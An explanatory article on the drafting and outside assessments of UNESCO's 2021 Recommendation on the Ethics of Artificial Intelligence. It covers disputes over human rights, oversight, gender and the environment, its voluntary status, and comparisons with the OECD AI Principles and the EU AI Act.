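# Assessments of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, 2021 to 2023

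## What the Recommendation says and how it was written

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a voluntary agreement among the member states of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) on how to develop, use and govern AI. In a UNESCO recommendation, the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, sets out principles and norms on a subject and invites each state to apply them through its own laws or other measures. The Recommendation is dated 23 November 2021, and UNESCO reports that its 193 member states adopted it by acclamation, without a counted vote. UNESCO presents it as the first global standard on AI ethics.

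The drafters produced several versions between May 2020 and June 2021, and outside readers published assessments of some of them during that time. A criticism of one version may not apply to the next, so each assessment needs a date.

### Values, principles and policy areas

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the published edition of the adopted text, has a preamble and 141 numbered paragraphs in eight chapters. Most of its substance is in three layers, ordered from abstract to concrete. The most abstract layer consists of four values: respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity; the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies.

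Ten principles follow: proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; protection of privacy and personal data; human oversight of AI systems; transparency, including explanations of how a system reaches its results; responsibility and accountability for what AI systems do; public understanding of AI; and adaptive governance involving many stakeholders. In paragraph 10, the drafters described the values as motivating ideals and said the principles spell out those ideals so that officials can work them into policy.

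The third layer consists of eleven policy areas, which take up more than half of the numbered paragraphs:

1. ethical impact assessment
2. ethical governance and stewardship
3. data policy
4. development and international cooperation
5. environment and ecosystems
6. gender
7. culture
8. education and research
9. communication and information
10. economy and labour
11. health and social well-being

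The Recommendation applies human dignity in both its principles and its policy areas. Under the principle of human oversight, states should make sure that people can always trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. The principle also holds that, as a rule, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. In the policy areas, states writing liability rules should not give AI systems legal personality (paragraph 68), and states regulating health care should make sure that humans always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment (paragraph 123).

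The drafters acknowledged in paragraph 11 that the values and principles can conflict. For instance, publishing how a system works may expose private data or make the system easier to attack. The drafters did not rank the values and principles. Officials are to weigh each case in its context, keep any measure proportionate, and comply with human rights law.

A short chapter on monitoring follows the policy areas. Member states should monitor and evaluate their own AI ethics policies "credibly and transparently", each according to its own constitution and form of government. UNESCO can help with methods and shared data, including a questionnaire on national readiness and a tool for assessing individual AI systems. States "may wish to consider" setting up an ethics commission or an AI ethics observatory. UNESCO has advertised the chapter as something other international instruments lack, but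 it creates no outside body to check on governments and leaves most of the monitoring to them.

### Why paragraph 2 has no single definition of AI

In paragraph 2, the member states describe AI systems as systems that can process data and information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, which typically includes reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. They did not offer "one single definition of AI", because such a definition "would need to change over time" along with the technology. They set out to cover the features of AI systems that matter most for ethics.

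The rest of the paragraph lists machine learning and machine reasoning as methods that an AI system may use. It extends the ethical questions to a system's whole life cycle, from research and design through trade and financing to disassembly, and defines an "AI actor" as anyone involved in any stage, including end-users. It also names areas where AI raises new ethical issues, including employment, health care, policing and democracy.

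Delegates disagreed even about this loose description. In UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, the experts had written of "technological systems". In April 2021, some delegates asked whether "socio-technological" would be more accurate, a word that also covers the people and institutions around the software. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the official record of the negotiations, shows that delegates left the paragraph in brackets, which usually marks wording not yet agreed. In June they dropped the adjective and kept "AI systems" to cover the broadest range.

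The open wording covers chatbots and image generators without amendment, even though they reached a mass public only after 2021. It would be less useful to a regulator who has to tell a company whether a given product falls under a rule, because a good deal of ordinary statistical software also learns from data and makes predictions.

### From the preliminary study to the adopted text

The work began in August 2018, when UNESCO's Director-General asked the organization's ethics advisory body, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), for a preliminary study of AI ethics. COMEST formed a working group with three outside experts to write it. Under UNESCO's rules, the General Conference can consider a proposal for a new recommendation only after a preliminary study has been done and the Executive Board has examined the proposal.

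The Board's comments appear in UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo relativo a la ética* (2019), the Spanish edition of the paper that went to the General Conference. Board members observed that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all applications of AI and backed a recommendation. They also wanted UNESCO to avoid duplicating the work of other bodies, to involve African countries and experts from developing countries, and to hold enough negotiating meetings in person at its Paris headquarters. In November 2019 the General Conference agreed to the project and asked for a draft by its next session, two years later.

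In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, balanced across UNESCO's regions. Because the pandemic prevented them from meeting in person, they worked online for six weeks. They produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May. One of the experts, the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, later said in an interview, Rathenau Instituut's *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, that starting from values let the group include nuances that would have been missing "had the dominant Northern vision prevailed". She was describing her own group's work, so her account is good evidence of what the experts intended but weaker evidence of what they achieved.

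UNESCO consulted on the May version from June to August 2020. It counted more than 800 responses to an online survey, more than 500 participants in regional meetings, about 500 participants in workshops run by partner organisations, and over 50,000 comments in total. The experts revised the text from August to early September. They are unlikely to have weighed each comment individually in that time, so the total is better evidence of the consultation's reach than of its influence on the wording.

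UNESCO then sent the revised draft to governments in September 2020 and asked for written comments by the end of the year. Forty-eight member states, about a quarter of the membership, and two observers replied. UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working the replies into a new draft. This draft was the basis for two rounds of online negotiations, on 26–30 April and 21–25 June. Around 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, including the United States, which was not then a member.

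The April session ran out of time after covering only a small part of the text, even though delegates had agreed to discuss only substantive amendments of high importance to their countries. The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, therefore arranged consultations between the two sessions with 130 experts from 70 countries. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, the experts met on 12 days over three weeks, for more than 40 hours, and went through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. The average was roughly eight minutes per amendment, although some paragraphs took hours. The consultations could not make decisions, so in June the full meeting approved the results paragraph by paragraph, and any state could reopen a point.

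Delegates worked by consensus, and many withdrew amendments that found no support. States that lost an argument could have their objections recorded, which Russia and Iran did most often. Both objected, for example, to a phrase on protecting whistle-blowers, saying their own laws made no such distinction. Iran also wanted a reference to "unilateral coercive measures", the diplomatic term for sanctions, which it said hold back AI in the countries they target. The majority thought this was outside UNESCO's mandate, and Iran instead got the words "including through multilateralism" in the preamble. Japan entered a reservation on legal personality for AI systems because it preferred to keep that discussion open. Singapore worried that a line about sharing code or datasets in serious human rights cases did not specify who would receive them. The disputes over the relation between ethics and human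 rights and over the words "on a voluntary basis" were more fundamental.

On 25 June the meeting finished UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the version that went to the General Conference in November. All 193 member states backed its adoption, but just over half attended the negotiations over its wording, and little more than a third sent experts to the consultations where most of the bargaining took place.

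### The OECD AI Principles and the EU AI Act

The preamble of the September 2020 draft had a long passage on AI frameworks from other organisations. Negotiators moved it to an annex of the rapporteur's report, partly because such lists go out of date quickly. Two of the efforts mentioned in the passage became the usual points of comparison for the Recommendation.

The OECD AI Principles are a non-binding recommendation that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 and later revised. The G20, a forum of large economies, based its own AI principles on them.

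The EU AI Act is the European Union's binding law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the month of UNESCO's first negotiating session, and it was still a draft at the end of 2023. It later became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI, built around the risk that each application poses.

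### Who assessed which version

The COMEST study was the earliest document to be assessed, although the assessment was not published until 2023. *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (Van Norren, 2023) critically reviews the study in the light of Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other persons. Van Norren had coordinated UNESCO affairs for the Netherlands from 2016 to 2020 and first presented the argument at a conference in 2021. Although the article came out more than a year after the Recommendation, its objections are to the study, and they apply to the Recommendation only where the adopted text kept the study's approach.

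Global Partners Digital (GPD), a civil-society organisation working on human rights and digital policy, followed the text for longest. It responded to the public consultation on the May 2020 version. On 30 April 2021, the last day of the first negotiating session, it published *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), an assessment of the draft under negotiation. A second article with the same main title, *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), published on 3 August, covered the text agreed in June. By then GPD had softened one of its main criticisms, about the place of human rights in the text, because the wording had changed. The April article therefore does not fully reflect GPD's view of the adopted Recommendation.

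The August article is safer to use. It also predates the November adoption, but the passages GPD quoted from the June text, on life-and-death decisions and impact assessment, appear in the adopted text without substantive changes.

Assessments of the adopted text started within weeks. On 9 December 2021 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit, published *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, a summary and critique by the AI policy researcher Angshuman Kaushik (2021). Kaushik considered the lack of a definition of AI significant and asked for clearer guidance on several provisions, such as the call for "appropriate measures" to monitor AI systems. He dates the adoption to 24 November, a day later than the Recommendation's own text does. Neuwirth (2022), a law professor at the University of Macau, discussed the adopted Recommendation in an opinion article for CGTN, a Chinese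 state broadcaster.

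## The breadth of the text: human rights, culture and the environment

In April 2021 GPD objected mainly that UNESCO had taken an "ethical" approach to AI instead of a human rights-based one, which would govern AI through the duties states already have under international human rights law. GPD did not oppose ethics as such, but argued that human rights law already covers most of the harms, including discrimination and invasions of privacy, and that the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011 clarify what states and companies should do about them. Human rights law also has a standing with governments that a new ethical framework would be unlikely to match. GPD warned that developing a separate ethical approach would imply that human rights law was unsuited to AI, and that governments could take advantage of this to write weaker standards. It thought some advocates of ethics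 were acting in good faith and others wanted to avoid their legal obligations.

The draft's poorly defined terms added to the worry. It did not fully define "ethics" or "ethical values", and it said AI should enhance "quality of life" and help ensure "just" societies without defining those terms either. GPD expected governments to interpret such terms as they liked and wanted them deleted.

GPD also thought the draft was too long and too detailed. It counted around 100 policy recommendations, some of them on taxation, employment and health care, where other international bodies were already working. The drafters had not ranked them by priority, so impact assessments and human oversight appeared alongside advice on museums and digital training for artists.

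### What had changed by August 2021

GPD was more positive about the final text. It found more references to states' obligations under human rights law, and thought ethics now mostly supplemented those obligations instead of replacing them. It also welcomed the new wording against social scoring and mass surveillance, which it read as a call for prohibition. It still complained about undefined terms and human oversight, and worried that UNESCO's planned Ethical Impact Assessment might distract from assessments based purely on human rights. It did not repeat its complaint about the number of recommendations, although the final text is just as broad.

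The drafts support GPD's view that human rights had become more prominent. In the preamble to UNESCO's September 2020 draft, ethics came first in the list of foundations for AI rules, and ethical values were to give guidance where legal norms were unclear or missing. The adopted text lists international and national law and human rights before ethics, and omits the phrase about missing norms. Paragraph 11 was about "inevitable trade-offs" between principles in the 2020 draft. In the adopted text, it requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

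GPD's remaining complaint about vocabulary, that "quality of life" and "just" societies are still undefined, is weaker than it looks. Paragraph 14 lets individuals and groups decide for themselves what quality of life means, as long as nobody's rights suffer. The September 2020 draft already had nearly the same clause, and GPD acknowledged that safeguard in August but said other undefined terms lacked one. However, paragraph 22 requires the role of AI in "peaceful and just societies" to be consistent with human rights, and paragraph 9 requires the promotion of all the values to comply with states' human rights obligations. These clauses do not define a just society, but they limit how loosely a government can interpret the phrase.

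### The same dispute among governments

Some governments shared GPD's fear. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, they worried that readers would conclude that human rights were inadequate and that ethics should replace them. They proposed amendments to the preamble, but many other states objected that these completely changed the preamble's meaning. The chair of the expert group assured the meeting that nobody intended to replace law. In the end, members insisted on a clear hierarchy, with human rights law as the most important source and ethical values offering guidance as the technology develops.

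Delegates also argued over a line about ethical standards helping to "harmonise" AI law across countries. Some pointed out that there was no international mandate for this and that varied national rules might be useful. They compromised on wording that ethical standards can help in "developing AI-related norms", in full respect of international law. Russia still entered a reservation, calling the new wording premature.

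Sticking closely to existing human rights law weakened part of the text, which GPD did not mention in August. Under the September 2020 draft, people "have the right to be aware" when a decision is based on an algorithm. Some states did not want to add to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, so the meeting kept the word "right" for privacy but dropped it for access to information and for being informed about algorithmic processing. Under the adopted paragraph 38, people "should be fully informed" instead.

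However, the same paragraph gained practical detail. Under the adopted text, people should be able to get the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make their case to a staff member who can correct it. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm can therefore expect more than under the draft, although their claim to it is weaker.

The most direct clash was over paragraph 65, under which states should make the conduct of AI actors consistent with human rights law. They should do so while giving full weight to cultural and social differences, including religious traditions and local customs, but "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Iran and Russia wanted to delete the reference to precedence, and Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and traditions. The other states considered the balance delicate and kept the original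 text.

A government that wants to put custom first can quote half of the sentence, but the other half would make that position hard to defend. Paragraph 61 would make it harder still, because it has no clause about custom and requires that new national AI laws "must comply" with human rights obligations.

### Human oversight: checking one criticism

In April GPD called a sentence on human oversight very narrow. The sentence, which also appears in paragraph 26 of the September 2020 draft, says that "final human determination should apply" in scenarios that involve life-and-death decisions. GPD wanted a human to make the final decision, or at least be available to make it, whenever an AI system's decision has a serious impact on someone's human rights, as in criminal sentencing.

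In August GPD quoted a different sentence, from paragraph 36: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." GPD considered this an improvement but still too weak, and asked for human oversight wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious implications for human rights.

It did not mention paragraph 26, which had become much wider. In UNESCO's text of 25 June 2021, more than five weeks before GPD's article, a human should also make the final decision when the impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse". The adopted text has the same wording, and other paragraphs add to it:

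| Paragraph | Decisions covered | Role for people |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Irreversible or hard to reverse, or life and death | A human makes the final decision |
| 36 | Life and death | As a rule, people do not hand these over to AI |
| 38 | Any that affect a person's rights and freedoms | The person can learn the reasons and ask staff to review the decision |
| 63 | Courts' use of AI | Safeguards protect the principle of human oversight |
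| 123(e) | Diagnosis and treatment | Humans always make the final decision |

So GPD understated what the final text contained. Its example, sentencing, would fall under both paragraph 26 and paragraph 63, since nobody can give back years spent in prison.

The adopted text still falls short of what GPD wanted. Many decisions with legal effects, such as refusing a welfare payment, can be undone later. For these, paragraph 38 offers a review after the fact, and no human has to be involved in the original decision. A family that goes without income for two months may not regard the refusal as easy to reverse, and the text does not specify who decides whether it is. GPD was right that the trigger for human involvement is narrower than "legal effects", but it is much wider than life-and-death decisions.

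### Ubuntu and the charge of Western bias

GPD wanted the text to rely more on human rights law. Van Norren (2020) made nearly the opposite complaint in *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu*, a draft conference paper that preceded the 2023 article on the same subject. Van Norren thought it was a mistake to assume that human rights automatically cover African ethics, because African interpretations of rights and duties differ from Western ones. Both papers criticized COMEST's 2019 preliminary study.

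The working paper gives an Ubuntu counterpart for each of COMEST's twelve principles. The counterpart to human rights is human relations, including those with past and future generations. In Ubuntu, autonomy belongs to the group as well as the individual, and democracy depends more on participation and consensus than on elected representatives. Van Norren thought COMEST's principle of "flourishing" fitted Ubuntu well, but could not tell whether it meant the flourishing of individuals or of society. The principle of responsibility applied to developers and companies, but did not address who benefits from AI or where the profits go.

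In Ubuntu, as van Norren describes it, a person acquires moral personhood over a lifetime, partly by looking after elders. If a robot takes over that care, the older person loses company and the younger person misses part of their moral education, even if the robot does every task well.

Van Norren called the published article exploratory because very little literature on AI and Ubuntu existed. During the later negotiations on the Recommendation, the United Kingdom asked where the content of paragraph 23 came from, and UNESCO's rapporteur recorded that the African philosophy of Ubuntu had inspired it. In the adopted text, the paragraph describes each person as part of "a greater whole", which does well when all its parts can do well. The rapporteur cited three writers, including the philosopher Mogobe Ramose, who is also one of van Norren's main authorities.

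Ubuntu ideas were more visible in UNESCO's September 2020 draft. The value that includes paragraph 23 was titled "Living in harmony and peace", and the paragraph said that the bond between people tended "towards consensus with others and harmony with the natural environment". By June 2021, the paragraph no longer mentioned consensus or harmony, which are both central to van Norren's account of Ubuntu. The privacy principle also lost a reference to privacy at the "collective level". Van Norren's article argues that Ubuntu calls for stronger protection of group privacy.

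The criticism that UNESCO's text focuses mainly on individuals is still partly fair, but some changes make it less so than it was of the study. Paragraph 14 now protects communities as well as individuals from harm, and paragraph 47 includes respect for Indigenous Peoples' self-governance of their data. Under paragraph 125, states should write guidelines for human-robot interaction, with particular attention to the care of older people.

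The culture chapter also touches on Van Norren's point about language. Much of the meaning of Ubuntu lies in the grammar of the Nguni languages of southern Africa, but developers build translation software mainly for English and a few other widely spoken languages. In paragraph 95 of UNESCO's adopted text, states "are encouraged" to examine how automated translation and voice assistants affect human language, including the risk that endangered languages disappear. Elsewhere in the chapter, states should ensure that recommendation algorithms make local content easier to find, and should assess how AI affects the owners of works used to train it.

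### Gender

The prominence of gender in the Recommendation has since won praise. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) searched the main international AI documents for explicit references to gender and for broader ideas, such as fairness, that could cover it. The OECD AI Principles mention gender once, in a phrase about reducing inequalities, and the G7's 2023 principles and code of conduct for advanced AI do not mention it. UNESCO's text puts gender "at the forefront of AI policy" and leaves less room for interpretation.

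The gender chapter, paragraphs 87 to 93, is unusually concrete. States should set aside public money for gender-responsive schemes, include a gender action plan in national digital policy, and consider gender in every Ethical Impact Assessment. Outsiders can check whether a budget line or an action plan exists, though the drafters did not specify how large or detailed it should be. Cupać's finding is about wording, not results, and the paper lists weak enforcement among the gaps in AI governance generally.

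"Gender" in the Recommendation mostly means women and girls. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, states kept that emphasis because women and girls face particular difficulties in AI and because gender equality is one of UNESCO's two global priorities. Russia objected to the phrase "gender diversity" in paragraph 92, but its objection failed.

A less visible change removed the explicit references to sexual orientation and gender identity. The September 2020 draft named both among the grounds on which nobody should face unequal treatment. The adopted list has "gender" and ends with "any other grounds". A working group drew up the new list in April 2021; the full meeting did not approve it then, but adopted it in June. The rapporteur gave no reason for the omission. One can still argue that "any other grounds" covers both, but a government that disagrees no longer has to explain away an explicit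 mention.

### The environment

Two of the four paragraphs that matter most for companies are in the environment chapter, and their requirements are demanding as written. Paragraphs 17 and 18 of UNESCO's adopted text set out the general value that people should protect and promote the flourishing of ecosystems throughout an AI system's life cycle, obey environmental law, and reduce the system's environmental impact, including its carbon footprint. Paragraphs 84 to 86 turn this value into policy.

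Under paragraph 84, states and businesses should assess and reduce the direct and indirect environmental effects of AI over its whole life cycle, including its carbon footprint, energy consumption and the extraction of raw materials for hardware. Paragraph 85 covers beneficial uses of AI, such as detecting pollution or predicting climate-related problems, with government incentives where needed.

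Paragraph 86 has the strongest wording. States should ensure that AI actors favour methods that need less data, energy and other resources. They should also develop requirements for evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that safeguards can justify its use. Without such evidence, the precautionary principle applies, which means holding back when harm is possible but unproven. If the environmental damage is disproportionate, "AI should not be used".

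These paragraphs set no threshold above which an assessment becomes necessary, no unit of measurement, no reporting format and no deadline. Suppose one company trains a model in a second company's data centre and a third company sells a service based on it. Paragraph 84 applies to all three but contains no rule for dividing up the emissions, so the companies could count them three times or each leave them to the others. Water use is not on the list, although the list is open-ended. The drafters also did not explain what the damage must be disproportionate to. A government could settle all of this in national law, but until it does, two companies could follow paragraph 84 in good faith and produce figures that nobody can compare.

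Scholarly judgments of these provisions from 2021 to 2023 are hard to find, and GPD did not discuss them in either article. Later work mostly uses them as a reference point. *Recommendations for public action towards sustainable generative AI systems* (2024), a French-language paper, cites paragraph 18, along with the OECD's recommendation, to show that environmental protection is part of AI ethics internationally. It also calls for more research to develop standards for generative AI's carbon footprint, and for similar work on water and materials, a level of detail that paragraph 84 lacks.

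UNESCO's voluntary Recommendation is more ambitious than the binding EU AI Act on the environmental impact of high-risk AI systems. As *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) points out, the Act does not require providers of these systems to monitor that impact. Article 95 leaves monitoring to voluntary action, and Article 112 allows for new requirements at a later revision.

### The case for breadth

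UNESCO defends the long list in paragraph 6. Other organisations had already published ethical frameworks, and the drafters wanted to go beyond values and principles to "concrete policy recommendations", with a strong emphasis on gender equality and the environment. UNESCO's rapporteur described the draft as an "ambitious yet policy-friendly blueprint" that includes existing human rights and extends ethical thinking to issues the law does not yet address. Most member states strongly supported it and considered UNESCO the right forum because of its nearly universal membership and its experience in the ethics of science.

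This answers part of GPD's case well. Human rights law gives plenty of guidance on discrimination and privacy, but much less on how much electricity a model should use or how voice assistants affect dialects. A text confined to existing rights would probably have had a thinner environment chapter, and perhaps no culture chapter.

The Recommendation does not answer the complaint about priorities. Under paragraph 48, policies should take account of each state's own circumstances and priorities, which leaves the ranking to governments. The wording gives a little guidance, since new AI laws "must" comply with human rights obligations, while states "are encouraged" to use AI in preserving cultural heritage. But most recommendations use "should", including those on impact assessments and on AI for museum collections. A government with a small budget could do the easy things first and truthfully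 report that it was applying the Recommendation.

Supporters of the Recommendation have also had to select from its topics. IRCAI's *The UNESCO Recommendation on The Ethics of AI* (2023) presents a brochure that IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia, helped the German, Dutch and Slovenian UNESCO commissions produce. It recommends the text's range of topics as a guide to dealing with AI in general, but concentrates on the central demands in health, culture, the environment, gender equality, and education and research. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a framework for measuring responsible AI, matches the Recommendation's policy areas to its own indicators. The environment and gender chapters each have one matching indicator, while development and international cooperation, the policy area of most direct concern to poorer countries, has none.

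## Voluntary status, and comparison with the OECD principles and the EU AI Act

At the end of the Recommendation's preamble, UNESCO's General Conference asks member states to "apply on a voluntary basis the provisions of this Recommendation" by passing laws or taking other steps, in line with their own constitutional practice and international law. It also asks them to involve businesses and other stakeholders, and to bring the text to the attention of the public bodies, universities and companies that work on AI.

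### The words "on a voluntary basis"

Russia proposed these words in 2021 to underline that the Recommendation was non-binding. UNESCO's rapporteur noted that several states thought this was already understood, but the meeting accepted the addition. It did not change the text's legal status, because UNESCO recommendations are not binding, unlike conventions, which bind the states that ratify them.

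After accepting the words "on a voluntary basis" in one clause, delegates argued hard over how strongly to word the next, which concerned businesses. They decided not to weaken it too much, partly because they had just accepted those words. The same reasoning helped defeat Russia and Iran's proposal to add a reference to domestic legislation to paragraph 75, on open data. A large majority replied that a non-binding text left national laws intact anyway. Governments seem to have accepted more demanding language because they were free not to follow it. Russia still entered a reservation, saying it might have difficulty implementing parts of the Recommendation.

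A smaller dispute concerned the word "constitutions". Some delegates pointed out that not every country has a written constitution, so the meeting chose "constitutional practice", the term in UNESCO's rules of procedure. Poland and Morocco objected that the two are different.

### Reporting to UNESCO

Applying the Recommendation is voluntary, but UNESCO's constitution requires states to report on it. Article IV gives them a year to put each new recommendation before their competent authorities, and Article VIII requires them to report what they have done about it. A United Nations (1953) document on these reports already listed a statement of the measures taken on recommendations among the required contents.

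UNESCO also requires states to report on other voluntary texts. In an evaluation of reporting on its cultural agreements, UNESCO (2024) noted that all member states must report on three recommendations on culture, although none is legally binding. A government can therefore choose not to act on AI ethics, but it should report that choice to UNESCO. When the General Conference adopted the AI text, UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, said the organization would ask states to report regularly on their progress.

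Many states do not reply when UNESCO asks for reports on its recommendations. Its fifth survey on a much older recommendation, about education for peace and human rights, covered 2009 to 2012 and received 55 national reports, from a little over a quarter of its members. About the same share of states sent comments on the draft AI text in 2020. Governments care more about AI now than they did then, so the response to a survey on the AI text could be better. But states with something to show are more likely to reply, so a summary of the replies will overstate what the average country has done.

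ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10*, a 2024 conference page of the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that over 50 countries were implementing the Recommendation through tools such as the RAM. This is a count of activity, since a country can complete a questionnaire without changing any law. The page also wrongly describes the Recommendation, which is voluntary, as a standard that "mandates" ethical conduct by AI systems and their developers.

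Russia wanted less monitoring than the text contains. It argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job, that such a long section on it was premature, and that UNESCO should provide its assessment tools only on request. Many states disagreed and pointed out that paragraph 49 already mentioned only "interested Member States", which means no government has to let UNESCO assess it.

### Whether a non-binding text can shape law

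Despite its objections to the content of the draft, GPD expected in April 2021 that the Recommendation would be influential. It argued that many states would turn to soft law for guidance because there was no global treaty on AI and no prospect of one soon, and that states would cite the Recommendation in other negotiations. UNESCO had the standing of a UN agency and had already written standards on bioethics and human genetic data. Its process was also open to all states, while the EU and the Council of Europe were regional.

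A treaty arrived sooner than GPD expected. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. However, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 13 AI documents from international bodies, no signatory had ratified it by March 2026. GPD's main point, that a government wanting worldwide guidance on AI had to look to non-binding texts, therefore held for nearly five years.

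Neuwirth claimed less for the Recommendation in a 2022 article and did not argue that it could guide legislation. Neuwirth welcomed it because it reflected "an emerging global consensus" on the risks of AI, and called it a good starting point for a global debate. Neuwirth was more worried that international organisations divide up the world's problems by subject, such as trade, health and labour, while AI cuts across all of them. A voluntary text from one of these organisations does not change that division. Neuwirth wanted to reform the whole international legal order in response to the problem.

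Lawyers disagree about whether texts like the Recommendation count as law. Some hold that a rule is either binding or not law, which makes "soft law" a contradiction in terms, while others see a gradual scale between law and non-law. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, did not choose between these positions and sorted 41 sets of AI guidelines by whether they were binding, who had issued them, and what legal effects they could have.

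Rochel separated strictly legal effects from looser ones. In the strict sense, a state's public commitment can create expectations under the principle of good faith, which requires states not to contradict their own conduct. It can also be early evidence of a custom, an unwritten rule that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Guidelines from companies or campaign groups cannot have these legal effects, but any guideline can be a step towards a binding rule, help people interpret existing rules, or give them a forum for debate. Rochel thought the Recommendation could create expectations of good faith because UNESCO's members had accepted it. The experts' 2020 draft had a weaker claim to do so, since governments had not yet agreed to it. Rochel also gave texts from international organisations a high score for inclusive process.

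The argument from good faith works in a narrow set of cases. If a government backed the Recommendation and later argued at the UN for giving AI systems legal personality, other states could fairly ask why it had changed its mind. But because that government also agreed that applying the text was voluntary, other states could hardly claim they had relied on the government to pass a law. The argument from custom is weaker, because custom depends on a sense of legal duty and the words "on a voluntary basis" are evidence against one. The reservations of Russia and others do not help either, because Rochel's own method includes reservations when scoring how firm a commitment is.

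The Recommendation's most likely legal use is to help courts interpret existing law. For example, a judge deciding what the right to privacy requires of an algorithm can cite it as evidence of what governments agreed in 2021, without treating it as binding.

### Vague terms and the position of companies

In December 2021 Kaushik accepted that all member states had agreed on the text, but doubted that they would know how to apply parts of it. One problem was the loose call for "appropriate measures" to monitor AI systems. Another was the provision that states acquiring AI for the judiciary should have oversight authorities, including data protection authorities, monitor its impact. Kaushik asked whether a data protection authority can supervise an independent court, and whether its work would overlap with that of the higher courts.

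The objection about courts is the stronger of the two. Binding laws, including the EU AI Act, also use words like "appropriate", and regulators, judges and technical standards gradually give them a meaning. The Recommendation has no court or regulator of its own, so each government has to work out the meaning for itself, which is inconvenient but possible. The problem with courts needs a rule, and the EU already had one in its data protection regulation, the GDPR. It bars data protection authorities from supervising how courts process data when the courts act in their judicial capacity. UNESCO's drafters could have added a similar sentence.

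*Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Lane, 2022) examines whether 99 laws, guidelines and strategies that affect AI, all from before June 2022, made it clearer how human rights law applies to AI. People harmed by an AI system need to know when they have a claim and where to take it, and governments need to know what they must regulate. Companies are the hardest case because international human rights law places no binding duties on them.

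Lane viewed the Recommendation fairly favourably. It is framed in terms of ethics, but protecting human rights is one of its stated objectives, and Lane thought ethical standards could partly make up for the slowness of human rights law. For instance, a UN working group began drafting a binding treaty on business and human rights in 2014, and eight years later it was still far from adoption. Lane also pointed to paragraph 48, under which states should ensure that businesses follow the Recommendation's values and principles, in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, a company should carry out due diligence by identifying the harm it may do to people's rights, preventing or reducing that harm, and accounting for how it did so.

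The Guiding Principles cover every industry, so a reference to them gives an AI developer little practical help. Lane found more detail in other documents, including the Toronto Declaration of 2018, in which the campaign groups Access Now and Amnesty International asked companies to submit high-risk machine learning systems to outside auditors. Lane considered the OECD's 2021 guidance on due diligence in AI supply chains arguably the most detailed international guidance for the private sector. The Recommendation shares two weaknesses that Lane found across the 99 initiatives. Few made it clear what companies and states should do, and many had only limited provisions for supervision and enforcement.

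Lane also saw an advantage in non-binding texts because they can address companies directly, while international law is built around states. UNESCO's negotiators made only partial use of this freedom. Paragraph 4 addresses the Recommendation to member states and offers "ethical guidance" to everyone else, including the private sector. Iran tried to add a reference in paragraph 61 to companies with effects beyond their own borders. Most states refused because it would have narrowed the paragraph, but they accepted similar wording in paragraph 38, on transparency.

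By 2026 the complaint about companies had become sharper. Golpayegani and colleagues wrote that non-binding AI guidelines placed no direct legal obligation on organisations or states, which had limited their practical effect, and that gaps in accountability remained along the chain of companies that build and use AI. This is a fair description of the Recommendation, because a company that ignores it has no duty to explain why unless a government has turned the relevant paragraph into law.

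### The three instruments side by side

Comparisons of the Recommendation with the EU AI Act made before 2024 were based on a draft of the Act. Lane, for example, found the standards in the Commission's proposal relatively detailed and hoped that the final version would do more to clarify how human rights law applies. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, starting with the bans in February 2025. Most of the duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

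The OECD also revised its principles in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 revision added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability, and more text on misinformation and on overriding or shutting down AI systems that behave in undesired ways. The table compares the Recommendation with the later versions of the OECD principles and the EU AI Act.

| | UNESCO Recommendation | OECD AI Principles | EU AI Act |
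|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 193 states in 2021 | 38 OECD members and eight other states | 27 EU states |
| Addressees | Governments, with ethical guidance for companies and others | Governments, with principles for companies and others | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI, including foreign ones if the results are used in the EU |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Non-binding political commitment | Binding, with no need for national laws to put it into effect |
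| Sanctions | None | None | Fines, highest for banned uses |
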